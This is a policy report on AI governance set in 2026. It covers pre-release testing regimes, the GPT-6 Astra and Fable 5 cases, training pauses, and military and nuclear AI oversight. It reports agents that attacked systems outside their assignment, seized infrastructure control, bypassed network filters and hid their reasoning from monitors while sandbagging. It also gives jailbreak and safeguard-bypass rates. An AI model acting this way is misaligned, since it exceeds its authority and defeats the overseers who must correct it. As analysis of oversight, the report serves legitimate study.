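Beijing might not believe the message, since a state that had launched an attack could call it an accident. Players in RAND's exercise foresaw this problem when they could not decide whether China was an enemy or a partner. A list of addresses would help because Chinese engineers could check and use it at once, and an attacker would be reluctant to supply one that worked. Chinese intelligence could also fairly easily compare the American statement about nuclear forces with what it could see.

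The history of military channels between the United States and China shows the risk of relying on goodwill. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The governments agreed in November 2023 to reopen it but rarely used it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss better crisis communication but gave no details of any agreement. The AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations that Bessent leads with Vice-Premier He Lifeng. This gives it access to senior officials, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could easily interrupt it.

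Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Setting up a small technical office on each side to exchange daily test messages and notices of any minor incidents would require little more cooperation than that. The governments could also agree not to close the line during an unrelated dispute, although nothing could force them to keep that promise.

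## Checks before a frontier model is released

In the United States, the developer of a frontier model runs most of the checks before release and decides whether the model has passed. Officials can test the model if the company lets them, but no law requires their approval before release. The government has forced a company to withdraw a frontier model only once, in June 2026, when the model was already on sale.

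### From finished training to public access

After training a model, a developer measures what it can do in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology. The developer compares the results with its capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. It can still release a model that crosses a threshold if it judges that its safeguards match the danger.

| Gate | Who tests | What might stop the model | Who can say no |
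| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's thresholds | The developer's own staff | A dangerous ability without adequate safeguards, or a tendency to exceed instructions | The developer's leaders |
| Government testing | CAISSI and the NSA; Britain's AI Security Institute | An unexpected ability, or a way around the safeguards | The developer; the testers can only advise |
| Outside evaluation | Independent organisations such as Apollo Research | Signs of deception or sabotage | The developer |
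| Staged access | Selected customers, while the developer monitors use | Misuse or failures in real work | The developer, sometimes under pressure from the White House |
| Full release | Users, researchers and other companies | A new way around the safeguards, or actual harm | The developer; the European Commission within the EU; the Commerce Department, if its use of export controls is lawful |

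Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of advisers recommends whether to release a model. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its revenue, can approve or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

Checks at release come too late for some dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so even a perfect release check would not have stopped them. OpenAI has since required GPT-6 Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) before its own staff can use them.

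### What US government testing rests on

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with five companies. Three joined in May. The other two, Anthropic and OpenAI, made their agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards and that the new agreements allow testing in classified settings. Testers need the weaker versions because they can learn little about how well a model could hack if it refuses every question about hacking.

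CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so a future administration could close it without asking Congress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a separate process for models that are good at hacking. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for that decision while it is still building a model. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’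 hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

This process is voluntary too. An earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, but Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI, The Next Web reported.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. The criteria look narrow because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order, although CAISSI might still test it under its own agreements.

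The NSA's director both oversees the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside body can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers' money, carry out the assessments. The agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also recommends publishing the criteria for "trusted partners", because a company that officials leave out currently cannot find out why.

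CAISI has had little influence on the most important decisions so far. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it played only a minor part when the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June and then delayed and approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders had more influence. The centre has about $15 million this year, while the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff. The British institute cannot block a release either, but in the safety reports for their summer models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit it with finding several weaknesses and the American centre with none. In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, so outsiders can no longer judge its work.

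Officials can sometimes delay a release without legal power. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said this should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). It had a strong reason to cooperate, since its main competitor had just lost two models because of a government letter.

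### Legal duties in Europe and the states

Since August 2025, the EU has required the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce serious risks. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, normally 10^25 computing operations in training. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each new model and normally use independent evaluators. The Commission does not approve models before they go on sale, and its power to order a withdrawal mainly applies afterwards.

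California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not give the state a veto over the release.

Audits are also entering the law in Illinois and California, but their effect depends on what happens after a bad result. The Great American AI Act, a bill drafted by two members of Congress, would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but would not force them to follow the auditor's recommendations, Transformer reports. Under such a law, a company could still release a model after an auditor found that the company had ignored its own threshold. It would have to explain that choice to customers, insurers and perhaps a court, which would be some deterrent.

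### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI first applied its highest hacking threshold, "Critical", to GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal tests over the previous few days and experts' assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Acting before it had proof was sensible, because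 waiting would have left staff using a possibly Critical model under weaker controls.

By 1 September OpenAI had proof that its model Astra could turn software flaws into working attacks. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests this ability on known flaws. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. During that test Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer underneath.

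OpenAI still judged the model safe enough to release. In tests that tried to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve therefore got past the model, which is why the company also runs separate programs, called classifiers, that look for dangerous exchanges. OpenAI also repeated the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, with decoy targets in the surrounding systems. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

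A result of zero is weaker evidence when there were fewer tests. If there were 100 tests, an invented figure, seeing no attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, if 1,200 agents were running at once, as in July, about 36 of them would attack something they should not.

OpenAI also published evidence of a weakness in its own safeguards. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose in an evaluation, the monitors did not detect this. Astra's hacking score was already at the top of the scale, so the finding matters more for a future model that appears to fall just below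 a threshold.

OpenAI's executives told reporters that GPT-6 Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safeguards, according to Yeni Safak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had only about three days to test the model, according to a summary by the software company MindStudio. Yeni Safak also reports that an experimental version gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice immediately. The White House review may have taken this incident into account, but nobody has published its findings.

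On 3 September, only 27 days after the first announcement about a possible Critical rating, the company began a staged release of Astra. Approved members of its cyber-defence programme got access that day, and other paying customers were to follow. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that users of the free tier and the cheapest paid plan would not get access. The most advanced hacking functions went to a smaller group of testers, so the safeguards relied partly on limiting who could use those functions.

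### What the British tests show

The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra on simulated systems, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through software or a supplier it relies on. Nobody had requested these attacks, and the targets were outside Astra's assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such attacks in 6.3% of runs. The institute reported the results on 28 September, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

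The results show that Astra will sometimes attack systems it has no permission to touch, and that in this setting it succeeded more than four times as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date". The two sets of tests do not strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI counted attempts on decoys and the institute counted completed attacks. The institute's figures would look much the same if GPT-5.6 Sol had tried as often as Astra but lacked the skill to finish. A buyer might not care about the difference, since a model that tries to break in and succeeds is worse than one that tries and fails.

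The test was run without the classifiers and monitors included in the version of Astra that customers use, and few customers give it tasks like the institute's. The 29.2% therefore does not measure how likely a customer's copy is to attack someone. Because the protections were off, the test also does not show whether they would stop the attack. Astra may also have recognised that the network was simulated, and it is unclear whether that made it more or less careful.

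Small changes in the set-up can greatly affect the results. MindStudio reports that in another set of simulated hacking exercises, Astra took unauthorised actions in 60 of 499 runs in an early configuration and in 2 of 500 in a later one. A regulator that made release depend on such a test would have to specify the version, the safeguards and the tasks in advance, or each side could choose the figure it preferred. In this case there was no agreed failure rate, and the institute's report appeared 25 days after the rollout began.

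Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had put GPT-6 Astra on sale despite its Critical hacking ability because the company trusted the model's behaviour and its safeguards, but it could not rely on GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour. The decision suggests that a developer's own checks can stop a release even when delay is expensive, though OpenAI set the standard and could lower it.

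### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version, with extra safeguards, of its powerful Mythos model, in early June 2026, after it had been through most of these checks. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

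Gold reports that Amazon then told the government it had found a way to get Mythos-level abilities out of Fable. The Commerce Department's export-control letter followed on 12 June and caused the suspension. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

That warning is fair if the standard is that no jailbreak exists, since Anthropic says every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to some narrow method. Officials could answer that a jailbreak matters more when the model is unusually good at hacking. But without a published standard, neither side could settle the point. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests the Commerce Department could publish technical criteria in a special holding category of its export rules, so every developer would know the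 threshold.

The models returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed off the market. Mythos had fewer safeguards, but officials knew who would use it, whereas anyone could buy Fable. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address" security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Researchers at the government's testing centre called Fable's new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", 9to5Google reports.

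Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" the model. Four weeks earlier, the President had signed an order stating that it was not meant to create an approval requirement.

### Pauses in training and testing

Companies also stopped work voluntarily in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to the Hugging Face attack. The company immediately paused models in its research computers that could run code or use tools with internet access, and resumed each type of work separately once engineers decided it was safe. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release.

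The new rules require stronger isolation from the internet and wider monitoring. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore have up to an hour before anyone stops it. This is much faster than the week OpenAI needed in July, but still slow compared with an agent that can copy files in seconds. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so a company under competitive pressure might be tempted to cut back on it.

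OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It said on 18 August that it wanted more evidence of alignment before restarting the run. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI wrote those requirements and judged that it had met them.

On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company stopped that run and then paused all other tool-using work with its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The bypass came 23 days after the August restart, so the earlier judgement that the controls were ready looks too optimistic, although the monitoring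 may explain the prompt response.

After its models broke into three organisations, Anthropic halted hacking evaluations run with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needed anyone's permission to resume. The return of Fable 5 is the only restart of the year known to have depended on a government's judgement, and in that case officials were considering a product's safeguards rather than the safety of training.

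### Promises of outside scrutiny

The industry has responded to the complaint that companies assess their own models by inviting in outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, the news agency ANI reported.

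Evaluators who worked inside a company could follow a model from early training and see incidents that never reached the public, and they would not have to learn a new system in three days. Their usefulness will depend on details that a promise leaves open, such as who pays them, whether they can enter any project uninvited, and whether, like inspectors rather than consultants, they can go to the government over the company's objection.

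On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems were working as their designers intended, and to try to ensure that their tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

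The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could ignore its auditor and release a model anyway. It still has some value because it includes Meta, which was not among the five companies with testing agreements in May. A chief executive who has signed a public promise beside the President will also find it awkward to refuse an audit. A company that advertised its compliance and then broke the promise might face a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving customers.

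Companies can weaken such promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unsafe development in February 2026 and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the exception would apply in a close race, when a company is most likely to cut corners. The summer's pauses show that Anthropic will still stop some work, but they lasted weeks and did not require it to give up a lead.

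### The case for a licence and the case against

The collective problem Anthropic describes is the best reason for a binding licence. If every developer had to meet the same standard before release, none would fall behind its competitors by waiting. Anthropic wants the government to have this power, provided Congress sets out the process in law. A licence would also replace the improvised letters and telephone calls of June 2026 with a standard that companies could read in advance and challenge afterwards.

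Licensing makes particular sense for models whose weights a developer intends to publish, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A mistake in the final check before release would therefore be permanent. By contrast, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers the company controlled.

Opponents of a mandatory review object to the delay. A 90-day review of Astra that began on 7 August would have ended on 5 November, nine weeks after the model was released. Defenders can also use Astra to find software flaws, and they would have had less help during those weeks while criminals and foreign states went on using other models. An American licence would also do little about a Chinese model that anyone could download. These objections do not rule out a short review, especially one that lets selected defenders use the model in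 the meantime, as the June order already does.

A stronger objection is that the government currently lacks the capacity. A centre with $15 million a year could not responsibly approve or reject the products of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and would probably depend on the companies' own evidence. Political favour could also decide who got a licence. Transformer attributes the Fable decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the President, and a statute alone would not remove them. In April the White House had pushed out the centre's new director after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic.

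A licence for release would also miss models still in testing, which caused the year's worst incidents. Congress would have to cover internal use, which would mean inspecting research that companies guard closely and that changes every week. Requiring a licence for each experiment would be unworkable. Congress could more realistically set safety conditions for any laboratory that works with models above a published threshold, and let inspectors check compliance at any time.

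A narrow licence is therefore easier to justify than a general one. It could apply only to models that an independent assessor had placed at or near a level such as Critical, require a decision within perhaps 30 days, and allow an appeal to a court. Congress would first need to give the testing centre a legal basis, more engineers and some protection from the White House. If it created the licence without these changes, companies would wait longer for decisions no better informed than those of June 2026.

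## Checks before a military AI is given wide latitude

When a military adopts an AI system, its commanders have to decide how much latitude to give it, meaning the range of things it may do without a new human decision. The wider the latitude, the more the result depends on the officials who approved the system, perhaps years earlier, and the less it depends on the officers present when it acts.

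| Latitude | Example | What people decide at the time | What officials decided at approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advise | Software ranks possible targets | Which target to attack, and whether to attack at all | Whether the rankings are good enough to show to officers |
| Select | Software picks one target and asks permission | Whether to accept that target | Which kinds of target it may propose, and on what evidence |
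| Act within limits | A drone attacks any radar of a listed type inside a marked area for one hour | The area and the hour | How often it may mistake something else for a radar |
| Act unless stopped | A defensive battery fires at whatever it classes as an incoming missile | Whether to intervene, if there is time | Almost everything else, including when to open fire |

An officer choosing a target can notice that a bus has stopped beside it. The official who approved the drone could not know about the bus, and could only ask how the drone behaves when vehicles are near a radar. In the last row, the operator has a veto but little chance to use it if the battery fires within a few seconds.

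The Pentagon sorts weapons by the operator's role, not by how sophisticated the technology is. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, while an autonomous one can select and attack targets by itself once activated. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch it and halt an attack, but the Pentagon calls it "operator-supervised".

### How an autonomous weapon gets approved

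Suppose a contractor proposes the radar-hunting drone. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not forbid it. The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this does not require a person to control the weapon by hand or approve each shot. Before the latest revision, the think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the policy never used the phrase "human in the loop".

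The drone would go through four checks, some of which overlap in practice:

1. Legal review. Military lawyers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether troops can direct it at military targets. They cannot judge a future attack, so the commander who launches the drone must still weigh the danger to civilians in that area at that hour.
2. Senior review before formal development. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must all approve.
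3. Testing. The drone has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator.
4. Senior review before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman sign again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

If the drone's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, testers have to evaluate it again. That rule suits a missile whose software changes every few years, but it would be much harder to apply to a weapon built on a commercial model that the supplier updates every few weeks.

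Testing can also miss rare errors, as with Astra's decoy tests. After 300 trials without a wrong hit, the drone's true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. That would mean about 20 mistakes in 2,000 wartime uses, and the enemy would be trying to cause more.

The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave it 90 days to issue an update and required it to review the policy every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. The Defense Secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so the committees may hear of a change before the public does.

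### What escapes the senior review

The Pentagon exempts several kinds of autonomous weapon from the two senior reviews. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists operator-supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks, systems that defend crewed vehicles or deployed drones, and non-lethal weapons used against equipment. These exemptions seem reasonable because nobody can approve each shot at a salvo of missiles. But they would probably cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, and Patriot has one of the best-documented records of killing friendly aircrew.

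The directive does not cover cyber capabilities. An AI agent that broke into foreign networks for Cyber Command would need an order from someone in the chain of command, but not the approval of the three officials who would have to approve the drone. The directive also leaves out software that is not itself a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that programs that combine sensor data, choose targets and decide when to strike should themselves count as weapon systems. That would close the more important gap, since a faulty target list can send dozens of crewed aircraft to the wrong places.

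The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver, which helps but does not block the weapon. It is also unclear how often the review happens. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or officials had waived it. In both cases, the procedure was still untested on a real weapon seven years after the Pentagon created it.

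### The push for speed in 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 left the directive in place but put more pressure on the people who apply it. The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and for the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It tells staff that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. It also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is a policy, not a statute, but the strategy does not make clear whether the board could waive its requirements.

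In April the Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the doctrine's chapter on the future describes a shift from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is a move from the second row of the table towards the fourth. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes a plan and the official described current practice. But the official's assurance is stricter than anything in the directive, and the Pentagon could drop it without changing a rule.

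Hegseth's memo on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September, gives lawyers 10 days to complete a review once they have the information they need. It forbids the services to repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk, and tells commanders to weigh the dangers of both delay and using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He issued a "corrected copy" in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Counting delay as a risk is sensible when drones are killing soldiers who have no defence against them, but it would be a poor rule for the radar-hunting drone, because a commander usually has other ways to attack a radar.

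The people who promote autonomous weapons may also end up judging them. Hegseth wants an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and the office planning it can already influence testing priorities across the services, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for that work (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

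The GAO surveyed one official from each of 10 military AI projects, out of more than 300. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, and four said the system's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 responses are too few to represent more than 300 projects. Those limits do not apply to the staffing figures for the division that teaches these principles across the Pentagon, which had filled three of its 10 posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

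### AI in nuclear command

The United States has publicly committed to keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons with a person. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review says a human will stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action.

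A more specific ban is probably no longer in force. The framework issued with President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from these nuclear steps. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", and does not mention nuclear weapons. It ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, either of which may restore the ban. The President's sole authority and the two-person rules do not depend on the ban. Still, the government could easily have repeated the one-sentence ban in public, and other nuclear powers will have noticed that it did not.

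China accepted part of the principle on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022, which also covered actions critical to informing and executing that decision. Russia has made no comparable public promise, and it inherited Perimeter, the Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons after the leadership's death. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement. None of these promises comes with inspections, and an inspector probably couldn't check them without seeing a country's most secret software.

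"Informing" is the important word, and the Lima statement lacks it. An AI system could influence a launch without breaking a promise of human control over the decision:

- It could combine satellite and radar data and display a single track labelled "missile, high confidence".
- It could discard a track as debris, so that no duty officer ever saw it.
- It could rank the President's options and estimate the deaths from each.

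In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers checked the warnings against raw sensor data. They could no longer do so if every command post received only the same AI-processed picture. The President would still decide, perhaps in four minutes, based on a picture that nobody in the conference had checked.

How many errors a human in the loop catches depends on the reviewer's time and information. Suppose, for illustration, that a system gives one wrong recommendation in 100. A reviewer with independent data and enough time catches nine errors out of 10, so one wrong recommendation gets through in every 1,000 recommendations. A reviewer who has ten seconds and sees only the system's own summary might catch one error in 10, letting nine through in every 1,000.

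### Two shootdowns in 2003 and one in 1988

During the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March 2003 and killed its two crew. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were too broad, the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked its normal links to headquarters. The operators had about a minute to decide. Britain's board of inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

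Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had successfully engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Two of its 11 successful engagements were therefore against friendly aircraft. The board noted that some 41,000 coalition sorties past about 60 Patriot units gave the system millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

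On 3 July 1988, by contrast, the machine's data were correct but the crew misread them. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. Crew members mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, although data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system, showed it climbing normally. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. All 290 people on board the airliner died. The Navy's investigators recommended that the ship's large displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

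These incidents are strong evidence about quick defensive decisions, because investigators had recordings and could question the crews. They also suggest that adding or removing a person does not by itself make such a system safe. The Patriot operators accepted a wrong classification, while the *Vincennes* crew overlooked a correct reading. The evidence is weaker for modern AI, because engineers wrote Patriot's rules by hand and could find the bad criteria afterwards, which would be harder with a neural network. Decisions made over hours also differ, because officers have time to telephone the airport.

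### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 games, and 16 games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, but all-out nuclear war was rare. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged up to surrender. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

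*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five older models each run eight fictional countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted considerably when the researchers changed the scenario.

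Payne's 95% figure comes from 21 games that he designed as severe crises with nuclear use as an option, so it does not estimate how often an AI would start a nuclear war. The models may have been imitating leaders from novels and strategy books, and no lives depended on their choices. No government is known to let a language model choose its military actions, and newer models may behave differently. Because no humans played the same games, the results also don't show how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules.

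The results bear more directly on advice. An overworked staff officer might ask a model to draft options, and a model that never proposes a concession would narrow those options before any leader saw them. The effect of deadlines is the most useful finding for an approving official, because nuclear command always works to a deadline. Testers could give a model the same crisis twice, with ten minutes to respond and then with ten days. If the advice changed, officers should not rely on the model in an emergency.

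### Who sets the limits, the supplier or the state?

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but the two sides later disagreed about its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When talks failed in February 2026, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work.

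Anthropic sued in two courts over being designated a supply chain risk, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and so far each side has won once. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful and said the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation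 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

A US federal court ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court delayed the ruling's effect, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

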